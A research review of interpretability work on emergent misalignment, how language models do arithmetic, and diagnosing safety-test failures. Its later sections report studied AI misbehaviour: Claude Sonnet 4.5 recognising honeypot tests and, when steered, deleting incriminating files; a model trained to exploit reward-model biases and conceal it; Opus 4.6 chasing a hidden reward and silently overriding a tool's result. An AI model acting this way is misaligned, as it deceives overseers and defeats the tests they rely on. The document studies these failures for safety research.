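In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. They compared four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with copies fine-tuned on insecure or secure code. Each model played 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and answered 30 questions about moral attitudes on a scale from 0 to 5. It answered every question ten times as each character.

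The characters' answers became more extreme after the models were trained on insecure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The answers also became less consistent. In GPT-4o, a character's repeated answers to the same question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge, so the damage seems fairly specific.

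However, much of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning in general. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as the inverse of the average spread among repeated answers. Consistency fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code.

They also looked for the collapse in the activations of one of the four models, Qwen3 235B, using 1,000 characters. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activations along directions at right angles to one another, the effective number of directions is

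(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four equal variances give a value of 4, while variances of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 16/10 = 1.6. Moving every character the same distance towards malice would leave this value unchanged, so a fall is evidence of something besides a simple shift. After training on insecure code, the value in the final layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model. This fall was about seven percentage points greater than the fall after training on secure code, but averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two was only half a percentage point. The behavioural evidence for a collapse is therefore stronger than the internal evidence.

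A shift towards a malicious character and a collapse can happen together. To separate them, Costa and Vicente suggest fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, that would show the shift can happen without the collapse. If the misalignment disappeared, the collapse might be essential to it, although the extra training could also have prevented the shift directly. Nobody has reported results from this experiment.

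### Is broad misalignment just easier to learn?

Another explanation, which Soligo and colleagues put forward in 2026, is that broad misalignment is an easier solution for training to reach than misalignment confined to one subject. A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose a model's tendency to give reckless answers is

tendency = b + c × m

where b affects every subject, and m is 1 for medical questions, 0 for unrelated ones and somewhere in between for related ones. Both b and c start at zero, and the training data consist of reckless medical advice. Since m is 1 in every example, increasing b reduces the loss exactly as much as increasing c. Gradient descent therefore increases them equally. If training raises the tendency on medical questions by 4, b and c each rise by 2, and the model becomes more reckless about everything. It has no reason to leave b alone unless the data also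 contain good answers on other subjects.

The toy model also predicts that misalignment will weaken gradually as questions become less like the training data. The tendency rises by 3 when m is 0.5 and by 2 on unrelated questions. Li and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 ordinary user prompts were from the average activation for the training data. They then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers for malice. Answers to more distant prompts tended to be less malicious, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They used the layer that worked best for each combination, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

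Li and colleagues argue that this counts against a general switch to an evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, malice did not consistently rise or fall with distance from the training data. The correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment generalised well from one subject to another, but less well from one task to another, such as from tutoring to giving critiques.

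Distance isn't a complete explanation either. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a prompt, how malicious the answers were often changed a lot, and distance did not predict the change. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores on other prompts predicted it better.

### Do these accounts conflict?

The easier-solution account explains why training would change something that affects every subject, and the persona hypothesis suggests what that something is. In the toy model, b could be how strongly the model represents the Assistant as reckless. The two accounts conflict only if broad misalignment is just as easy to learn in a model that has no suitable persona.

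Some experiments that seem to test the persona hypothesis can't distinguish it from the easier-solution account. If bad advice is evidence about a character, bad advice on several subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount on one. But the toy model gives a similar prediction without including characters. With four subjects, each subject's c is trained on only a quarter of the examples, while b is trained on all of them. Raising the tendency on every training subject by 4 now raises b by 3.2, so unrelated questions are affected more than after training on one subject. In Nadaf's experiment, 26.9% of answers were misaligned after training on four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

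Blocking the persona subspace is more informative. If broad misalignment is merely the easier of two solutions, a model trained with the subspace blocked should learn the narrow one and give bad advice only on the training subject. In Nadaf's study the model learned neither the broad nor the narrow behaviour, which suggests that both used the same subspace. But Nadaf judged both on the same scale of alignment, so the result might only mean that the intervention made all answers more aligned. A separate measure for the training subject, such as whether the model still repeats particular false claims from the data, would help to settle this.

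### Manner or goals?

Marks and colleagues argue that to predict what a character in a story will do next, a model has to represent the character's goals as well as its manner. They include goals among the traits that later training refines, but the experiments provide less evidence about goals than about other traits.

The Assistant axis does not distinguish good aims from bad ones. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet models playing a demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harm (between 0.39 and 0.52), perhaps because a model that leaves its default role can play a harmful character but won't necessarily do so.

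The vector for evil comes closer, since its definition includes actively seeking to harm people. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked which reasons for harm appeared in the answers used to build their vector, using a psychologist's four categories: harm as a means to an end, revenge for a wounded ego, harm in the service of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. The answers were mixed, though ego and ideals were rare, and pleasure became more common as pretraining went on. Averaging over them gives a vector that can make a model recommend harm, but we can't tell from the vector what the harm is for.

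What a model writes about its goals is also weak evidence. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclip-making is the standard example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training gave Claude such a goal. The model more likely wrote what a fictional AI would say.

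A model could also pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that is trained to keep users engaged and learns to switch to whichever character holds each user's attention. No character would need to want engagement, so a researcher who examined each character separately would miss the goal.

One experiment suggests that preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's own answers. Researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with heads for a simple probability problem and tails for working out how to poison a city's water supply. They cut the message off before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model usually showed no such bias across similar messages. The Assistant's preferences may have spread to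 text the model wrote as the user, or the model may have preferences that don't belong to any character.

Evidence of a goal would have to come from cases where the same aim calls for different behaviour, such as flattering one person and threatening another to get the same password. A feature that represented the aim should be active in both cases, and suppressing it should stop the model from trying to get the password either way. Most experiments on personas score single answers, which can show that a model will lie or recommend a crime, but not what it would do if its first attempt failed.

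## What did arithmetic mistakes reveal about how models calculate?

Arithmetic is easier to study than character or goals because a sum has one right answer and well-understood intermediate steps, which let researchers check a proposed mechanism more strictly. Nobody knows what a correct internal account of character or goals would look like. One of the best-known mistakes of 2024 was also in arithmetic, when many language models gave 9.11 as larger than 9.8.

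### Bible verses and dates

In October 2024, the nonprofit research lab Transluce used this mistake to demonstrate Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons (single units inside an MLP) in Llama 3.1 8B most influenced an answer and lets the user suppress them. When the model answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, the influential neurons included some associated with Bible verses and some with dates. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so a model that treated the numbers as verses or dates would put 9.11 higher. Transluce found that suppressing these neurons made the model more accurate on such comparisons.

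The improvement shows that the neurons contributed to the mistake. It is weaker evidence that the model confused decimals with verses, because that claim depends on the neurons' labels. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a fine-tuned language model to describe every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. On automated measures, these descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. But a neuron labelled "Bible verses" might respond to any two small numbers with a punctuation mark between them. Suppressing it could then help even if the model represented nothing about the Bible.

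*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation. A model often receives 9.11 as the three tokens "9", "." and "11". The paper argues that the model then compares the last tokens as if they were whole numbers, and picks 9.11 over 9.8 because 11 is more than 8.

Both explanations imply that the model should also say 8.12 is larger than 8.7. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) tested five pairs of decimals on the same Llama model, which answered correctly for 8.7 and 8.12 and failed only on 9.8 and 9.11 and on 10.9 and 10.11. Even for 9.8 and 9.11, the model always answered wrongly when the question came between "Q:" and "A:", but always correctly when the question was followed only by "Answer:". The numbers were the same in both prompts, so neither explanation can be complete.

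Sandoval could repair the mistake by copying the output of one attention layer from the successful prompt into the failing one. The repair didn't work for 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair that had failed. Sandoval's explanation is that even-numbered attention heads compare numbers and odd-numbered heads do something else. This is doubtful because heads are numbered largely arbitrarily. Sandoval also writes in one place that all 32 heads are necessary and in another that any eight even-numbered heads are sufficient.

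No one seems to have published a score on this question for the leading models of 2026, which now solve research-level problems in mathematics. The mistake is mainly of historical interest, but researchers were already asking more broadly how models calculate.

### A bag of heuristics

A model could do arithmetic by following a general procedure, as children do when they add in columns, or by memorising answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) investigated which method models use. It studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts they completed correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". Each number was small enough to be a single token.

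To find the circuit, they used activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the output of a single attention head or MLP with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If r is the first prompt's answer and r′ is the second's, the effect of the replacement is

E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P* is the same probability afterwards. Suppose the replacement cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The two terms are 2 and 1, so E is 1.5. A part of the model that played no role in the sum would score about zero.

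In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages over many arithmetic problems, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave to the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later MLPs, or 1.5% of that MLP's neurons, were enough to produce the answer.

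Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result had a particular remainder after division. Neurons that responded to only one of the two numbers often passed information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly. An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, though the researchers had chosen the types by looking for patterns people would recognise.

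No single rule has to identify the answer. Suppose three neurons each add one point to every number that satisfies their rule:

| Candidate answer to 226 − 68 | Between 150 and 180 | Between 140 and 160 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The rules are invented, but the real neurons combine the same way. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the model adds up many partly reliable rules in no particular order.

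If this account is right, switching off one type of rule should mainly harm the sums it applies to. On average, accuracy on those sums fell by 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The model still got most of the affected sums right, as we would expect if several rules support each answer. The researchers then chose which neurons to switch off for each sum separately, using only its numbers and the rules that should apply. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules.

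The account explains mistakes less well. The researchers first guessed that the model fails when too few rules apply, but the sums it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the sums it got right. On the sums it got wrong, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer on average. That is consistent with the account, but a small average difference is not enough to reliably predict which sums a model will get wrong.

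The heuristics also developed gradually. In earlier saved versions of Pythia 6.9B, neurons that were still part of the mechanism at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The researchers found no sign that the model had earlier relied on a different method, though they could only examine it from when it became good at arithmetic.

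### Numbers as waves and circles

A few months earlier, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had described how models add in terms of periodic functions, which repeat at regular intervals. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They then converted the activations at each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. In the middle layers, the prediction was often wrong but within 10 of the correct answer, and later layers corrected it.

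For 15 + 93, one MLP raised the scores of all even numbers, a wave that peaks at every second number. Others favoured numbers ending in 8, like the answer, 108. Waves with long periods favoured numbers near 108. Any one wave leaves many candidates, but the five largest waves together peaked at 108.

These waves depended on pretraining. A copy of GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on the same sums showed none of the short-period waves and was less accurate. When the researchers gave the untrained network a pretrained model's vectors for number tokens, the network learned to add perfectly. A model apparently learns a useful representation of numbers from ordinary text and then uses it to learn addition.

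Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave this representation a definite shape. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a mixture of nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair maps the number to a point on a circle, and the point goes round once each time the number increases by T. Combining a line with a circle makes a spiral, so the researchers call the shape a helix.

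Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees (the position of 6) and 59 at 324 degrees (the position of 9). These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. On a circle with a period of 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 342 degrees after removing full turns, which is the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name researchers had already given to a method found in very small networks.

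To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers replaced the activation for a number with the nine-part approximation. In GPT-J, this restored most of the real activation's effect on the answer, and it restored more than a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions did. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. For three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the statistical summary worked better, so the helix probably isn't the only structure the model uses for numbers.

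The researchers also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads move the two helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But they could not find the step that adds the angles. They suggest that the model uses an identity such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and they could not isolate that calculation. The helix also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, which was the most accurate of the three models, with 98% of sums correct compared with 80.5% for GPT-J. The explanation is therefore weakest for the model that adds best.

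### Two paths to 95

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph, the method also used to trace refusals in that model. The graph has two main paths that run in parallel.

| | Approximate-size path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes from the inputs | One number near 36, one near 60 | One number ending in 6, one ending in 9 |
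| What it concludes | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Numbers that end in 5 include 85, 95 and 105, and the closest to the estimate of 92 is 95. The approximate path supplies the tens digit, so the model doesn't need to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 as the school method does. If this is right, an estimate that is slightly too low should produce an answer that is wrong by exactly ten. For example, an estimate of 88 would lead to 85 instead of 95.

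To test the paths, the researchers suppressed some features by reversing their sign. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. It kept the tens digit and apparently added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. If so, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The experiments support the division into two paths, but they don't show exactly how Claude computes the last digit when part of its input is missing.

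The key step in the last-digit path is a lookup feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Claude has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. Ameisen and colleagues can explain why a model would need such features. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is positive. When those inputs come separately from the two numbers, we can write the total as g(a) + h(b), and the following is always true:

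[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four contributions and so their totals can't both be zero or negative. The feature therefore can't represent "the sum is 5", and a model needs an intermediate step between reading two numbers and representing their sum. This explanation is stronger than a list of features because it follows from how the network is built and should apply to any model built the same way.

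### Rival theories or different levels?

These accounts overlap a lot. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, but we can also describe its activity as a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at 5, 15, 25 and so on. A rule for sums between 90 and 100 looks like part of a wave with a long period. Ameisen and colleagues found both kinds of feature in Claude. They say their results broadly agree with the bag of heuristics. They also say the periodic account complements theirs, since it starts from how a model represents numbers and theirs starts from the steps the model takes.

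But the accounts differ in more than vocabulary. Some important features in Claude respond to numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 95, and periodic functions do not describe these features well. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that periodic features are only part of the mechanism. Researchers also disagree about the roles of attention layers and MLPs. Zhou and colleagues found that attention layers in GPT-2-XL mainly worked out remainders, while MLPs estimated the size of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention in GPT-J mostly moved the numbers and MLPs did the adding. Both findings could be right, because the models differ and Zhou's group had fine-tuned theirs on addition.

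The clearest disagreement is about whether the models have learned an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that they have not, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see striking evidence that they have. A model using the clock algorithm should add any two numbers equally well, but all three models in the helix study did worse on larger ones. Either noise in the representation or rules that cover only some cases could produce that pattern. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to find the step that combines the angles, which is still missing, or show that separate rules do its job.

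### Longer sums and reasoning models

Most of this work concerns small numbers and single-token answers. Adding six-digit numbers in writing is a different task. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied sums of two to six digits in Olmo 3 7B, using versions saved after successive stages of post-training.

Probes could predict from the activations whether a column would receive a carry. Dalton then tried to change the carry in pairs of problems where this should alter only one digit of the answer. Steering along the probes' directions failed, and direct activation patching never produced the right answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced it in 1.6% of 64 pairs for the earliest version and 12.5% for the final one.

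Dalton argues that published addition circuits leave carrying unexplained, which casts doubt on whether they show what the model does. Dalton also allows that the model may not use a carry as a separate quantity. Claude seems not to need one for 36 + 59, although a probe might still detect one because the two numbers determine it. We can't tell from the failed interventions whether the carry is absent, spread over many components, or somewhere Dalton didn't try.

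A model that reasons in writing does some of its calculation in the text, so a circuit that produces one token explains only part of the calculation. Dalton had each version of Olmo finish solutions that another version had written. All of them did best with solutions from the final version, which had been through reinforcement learning. In that version, blocking attention to two neighbouring steps, one that produced a carry and one that used it, changed the corresponding digit more often than blocking two random steps did. Blocking the carry steps also disturbed other digits, so the model may have lost more than the carry.

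Long calculations may also go wrong for a reason that none of these circuits covers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that errors arise when a task contains many similar tokens and attention does not pick out the right one precisely. The paper turns this into a formula for the error rate and tests it on DeepSeek R1, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. The formula matched the observed rates in several cases, including some in which the prompt spelled out the algorithm. A model could therefore have a sound method and still make mistakes because its attention is imprecise. This account predicts how often large models fail, which the bag of heuristics has not done, but it doesn't describe how they calculate when they succeed.

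### Does any of this apply beyond arithmetic?

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active in texts that contain no explicit sum. Researchers at Anthropic found it in a table of astronomical observations, where Claude had to predict when a measurement would end, and in academic references. One reference cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960. A volume's year of publication is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 was published in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence of unification, because the result of an intervention on a very different text could be correctly predicted from a feature identified in a plain sum.

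*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) similarly reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Both cases involve addition, so they show that a model reuses a mechanism wherever a calculation is useful, but not that it reasons about other subjects the same way.

The Anthropic researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the textbook method, and it does not match the two paths in the graph. A model learns to explain addition from written explanations, but it learns to add through whatever changes to its weights reduce the training loss, so its explanation may not match its method. The same mismatch could occur when a model explains a refusal or describes its goals.

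### Did the bug lead to the discoveries?

The broader findings did not come from work on the mistake about 9.11. Zhou and colleagues published before Transluce diagnosed it. Nikankin and colleagues published in the same month as the diagnosis, and were asking whether models do arithmetic with algorithms or by memorisation. Kantamneni and Tegmark built on studies of tiny networks. Ameisen and colleagues tested their method on addition because it is one of the simplest things that most models do competently. By the definition used here, only the work on the 9.11 mistake was clearly applied, so the other studies are better evidence for what curiosity-driven research can achieve.

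These findings also haven't explained the original mistake, since they mostly concern adding and subtracting whole numbers, not comparing decimals. The closest later work is *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which extends the idea of a bag of heuristics to comparisons between measurements. A model that relied on the numbers alone would rank 900 metres as longer than 2 kilometres. Relying on the units alone would give the right answer for this pair but fail on others. The study's methods can't rule out exact calculation, which a model may use alongside heuristics.

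Sandoval's results suggest a way to connect the two lines of work. In the same format, the same model compares 8.7 and 8.12 correctly but 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly, so a researcher could trace both comparisons and look for where they first differ. If neurons for dates cause the error, they should be much more active on 9.11 than on 8.12.

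## What has diagnosing failures in training and testing taught?

A model's mistake about 9.11 is obvious, but a safety test that has stopped working can make a model look safe. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model never misbehaved in tests where its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved about 11% of the time. Either the new model was safer or it had learned to recognise the tests. Researchers investigated because they needed to know how far to trust the result, which is a separate question from whether they also learned something about models in general.

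### Steering against awareness of being tested

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model said it was being tested in more than 80% of its responses to 100 honeypot prompts. Honeypots are invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave, such as by letting it delete evidence against itself while nobody is keeping logs. The researchers also compared snapshots of the model from different points in training and found that features for fake content, fiction and machine-generated text had become more active on tests like these.

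To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers steered against it with ten SAE features and four vectors. They made each of the four vectors from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The vector is the difference between the two prompts' final activations, as in difference-in-means with one prompt on each side. The researchers subtracted a multiple of each vector at every token.

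| Test | Responses that mention testing, without steering | Misaligned without steering | Highest misaligned rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often, and some made it misbehave. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength caused no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was not just due to disturbing the model. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of testing, it deleted the files. Unspoken awareness of being tested may therefore have contributed to the original refusal.

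*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this case as a model for the field. It concludes that the tests had been measuring the model's awareness of being tested instead of its alignment, and that interpretability researchers fixed them. It also points out that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, despite researchers' years of work on SAEs. But the simple method was not the best in every test. In longer audits, where another model set up scenarios and questioned Sonnet 4.5, the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content was one of two vectors that increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

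Anthropic's weaker conclusion, that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, fits the evidence better. The 8% figure comes from the most effective of 14 vectors, at strengths the researchers adjusted to produce visible effects, and most of the vectors gave 5% or less. The figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave if it thought a situation was real. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved much more under the same steering, sometimes more than Sonnet 4, so later training must have improved the model in other ways.

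### Does the vector contain more than awareness?

Steering against awareness tests whether awareness affects behaviour only if the vector represents nothing else that affects behaviour. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for awareness of being tested and one for the tendency to act ethically, and a honeypot gives (4, 4). Subtracting the vector (1, 0) three times leaves (1, 4), so only awareness changes. But if the pair of prompts produces the vector (1, 1), subtracting it three times leaves (1, 1). The model then mentions tests less and behaves worse, even if its awareness never affected its behaviour.

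Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to represent it. But if a model has learned to be especially careful during tests, the words "undergoing testing" could activate both the idea of a test and the carefulness, even though they don't mention behaviour. The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. Anthropic noticed that the steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios.

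Responses produced without steering offer a partial check. The researchers took 1,000 of them from the earlier snapshot. Among those that did not mention testing, the activity of four awareness features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain at most a small part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

A better check uses models whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua, who worked on the same problem, describes a project in which researchers trained models to act differently in tests and in deployment, so they knew what a successful intervention should reveal. Steering made the models show their deployment behaviour on prompts that would normally bring out their test behaviour. This supports the method, though it can't show what the vectors in Sonnet 4.5 contain.

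The finding also failed to carry over to a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Hua reports that when Anthropic used the same kind of steering on it, the model talked less about tests but misbehaved barely more often. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling honeypots. Hua tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well. If so, the link between awareness and good behaviour came from particular training data and is not general to language models. Alternatively, the steering may not have removed enough of the awareness, since Opus 4.5 still sometimes mentioned tests.

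The investigation gave developers a reason to make their tests more realistic, but Anthropic still does not know how recognising a test affects Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. The model may not be hiding bad intentions, since recognising a test might just remind it of its principles.

### Translating activations into text

Steering only tests ideas that a researcher already has. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary words without needing a question from the researcher. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

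The two models train together. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the aim is to make the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖², as small as possible on average. The reconstructor learns this directly, by comparing its output with the original. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions. The researchers measure success as

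variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore began by training both models on readable summaries of texts, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. They also tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing their order and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information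 must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Failures in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

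The model seemed to be predicting the user's native language from faint clues, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

This is one of the best diagnoses in applied interpretability because the descriptions led to a specific claim about the training data that could easily have been false. To confirm that these examples caused the behaviour, the researchers would have to retrain the model without them. The repair is simple, since a developer can correct the data. The more general lesson is that the model seems to have responded to faulty data by learning what connected the prompts with the answers, which fitted the examples better than switching languages at random would have. Emergent misalignment may involve something similar,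 if the persona account is right.

In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote the answer, so it had probably not planned to mislead. An attribution graph confirmed part of this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

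The model also sometimes calculated an answer of 24 but repeatedly wrote 48. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer from its training data, and they used NLAs to investigate.

Researchers can also use descriptions to steer a model. In a small experiment, a prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of an activation in the prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering with the difference between the two outputs made the model give odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention any particular answer, so this is good evidence that the description captured something the model used in choosing. However, small changes to the prompt altered the original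 behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### How far can the descriptions be trusted?

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. One description, generated from a text about Korean history, included a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But they could only check claims about the input text, and nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model believes or intends.

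For the initial training, the researchers asked another Claude model to summarise texts by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read them. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer things that the activation does not contain.

To test claims about belief, the researchers returned to models' awareness of being tested. They counted a response as showing awareness if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the measure in the expected direction, and making prompts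 more realistic tended to lower it.

These results show that the measure tracks something related to awareness, but not that it reliably estimates what the model believes. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model openly mentioned the test more often than the NLA detected awareness. The NLA's descriptions did not reflect those remarks, even for tokens next to them.

The researchers also tested NLAs on a model with a known hidden motive. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. An AI agent equipped with an NLA could discover the hidden motive without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But success depended on the layer, and the output of an NLA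 from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

NLAs can therefore suggest what a model represents at one point, but they do not show how it computes anything. In the rigged calculator case, the researchers needed an attribution graph to see how the model's own answer prevailed. NLAs help researchers find mechanisms mainly by suggesting where to look.

### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

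A diagnosis can also be useful before a failure occurs. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson without changing its training data. They found directions for unwanted concepts and ablated them throughout fine-tuning.

The toy model of reckless advice shows why this might work. Training on medical advice raised b, which affects every subject, and c, which affects only subjects like medicine, by 2 each. If ablation keeps b at zero, c has to rise by 4 to fit the same data, and the model's answers on unrelated subjects do not change.

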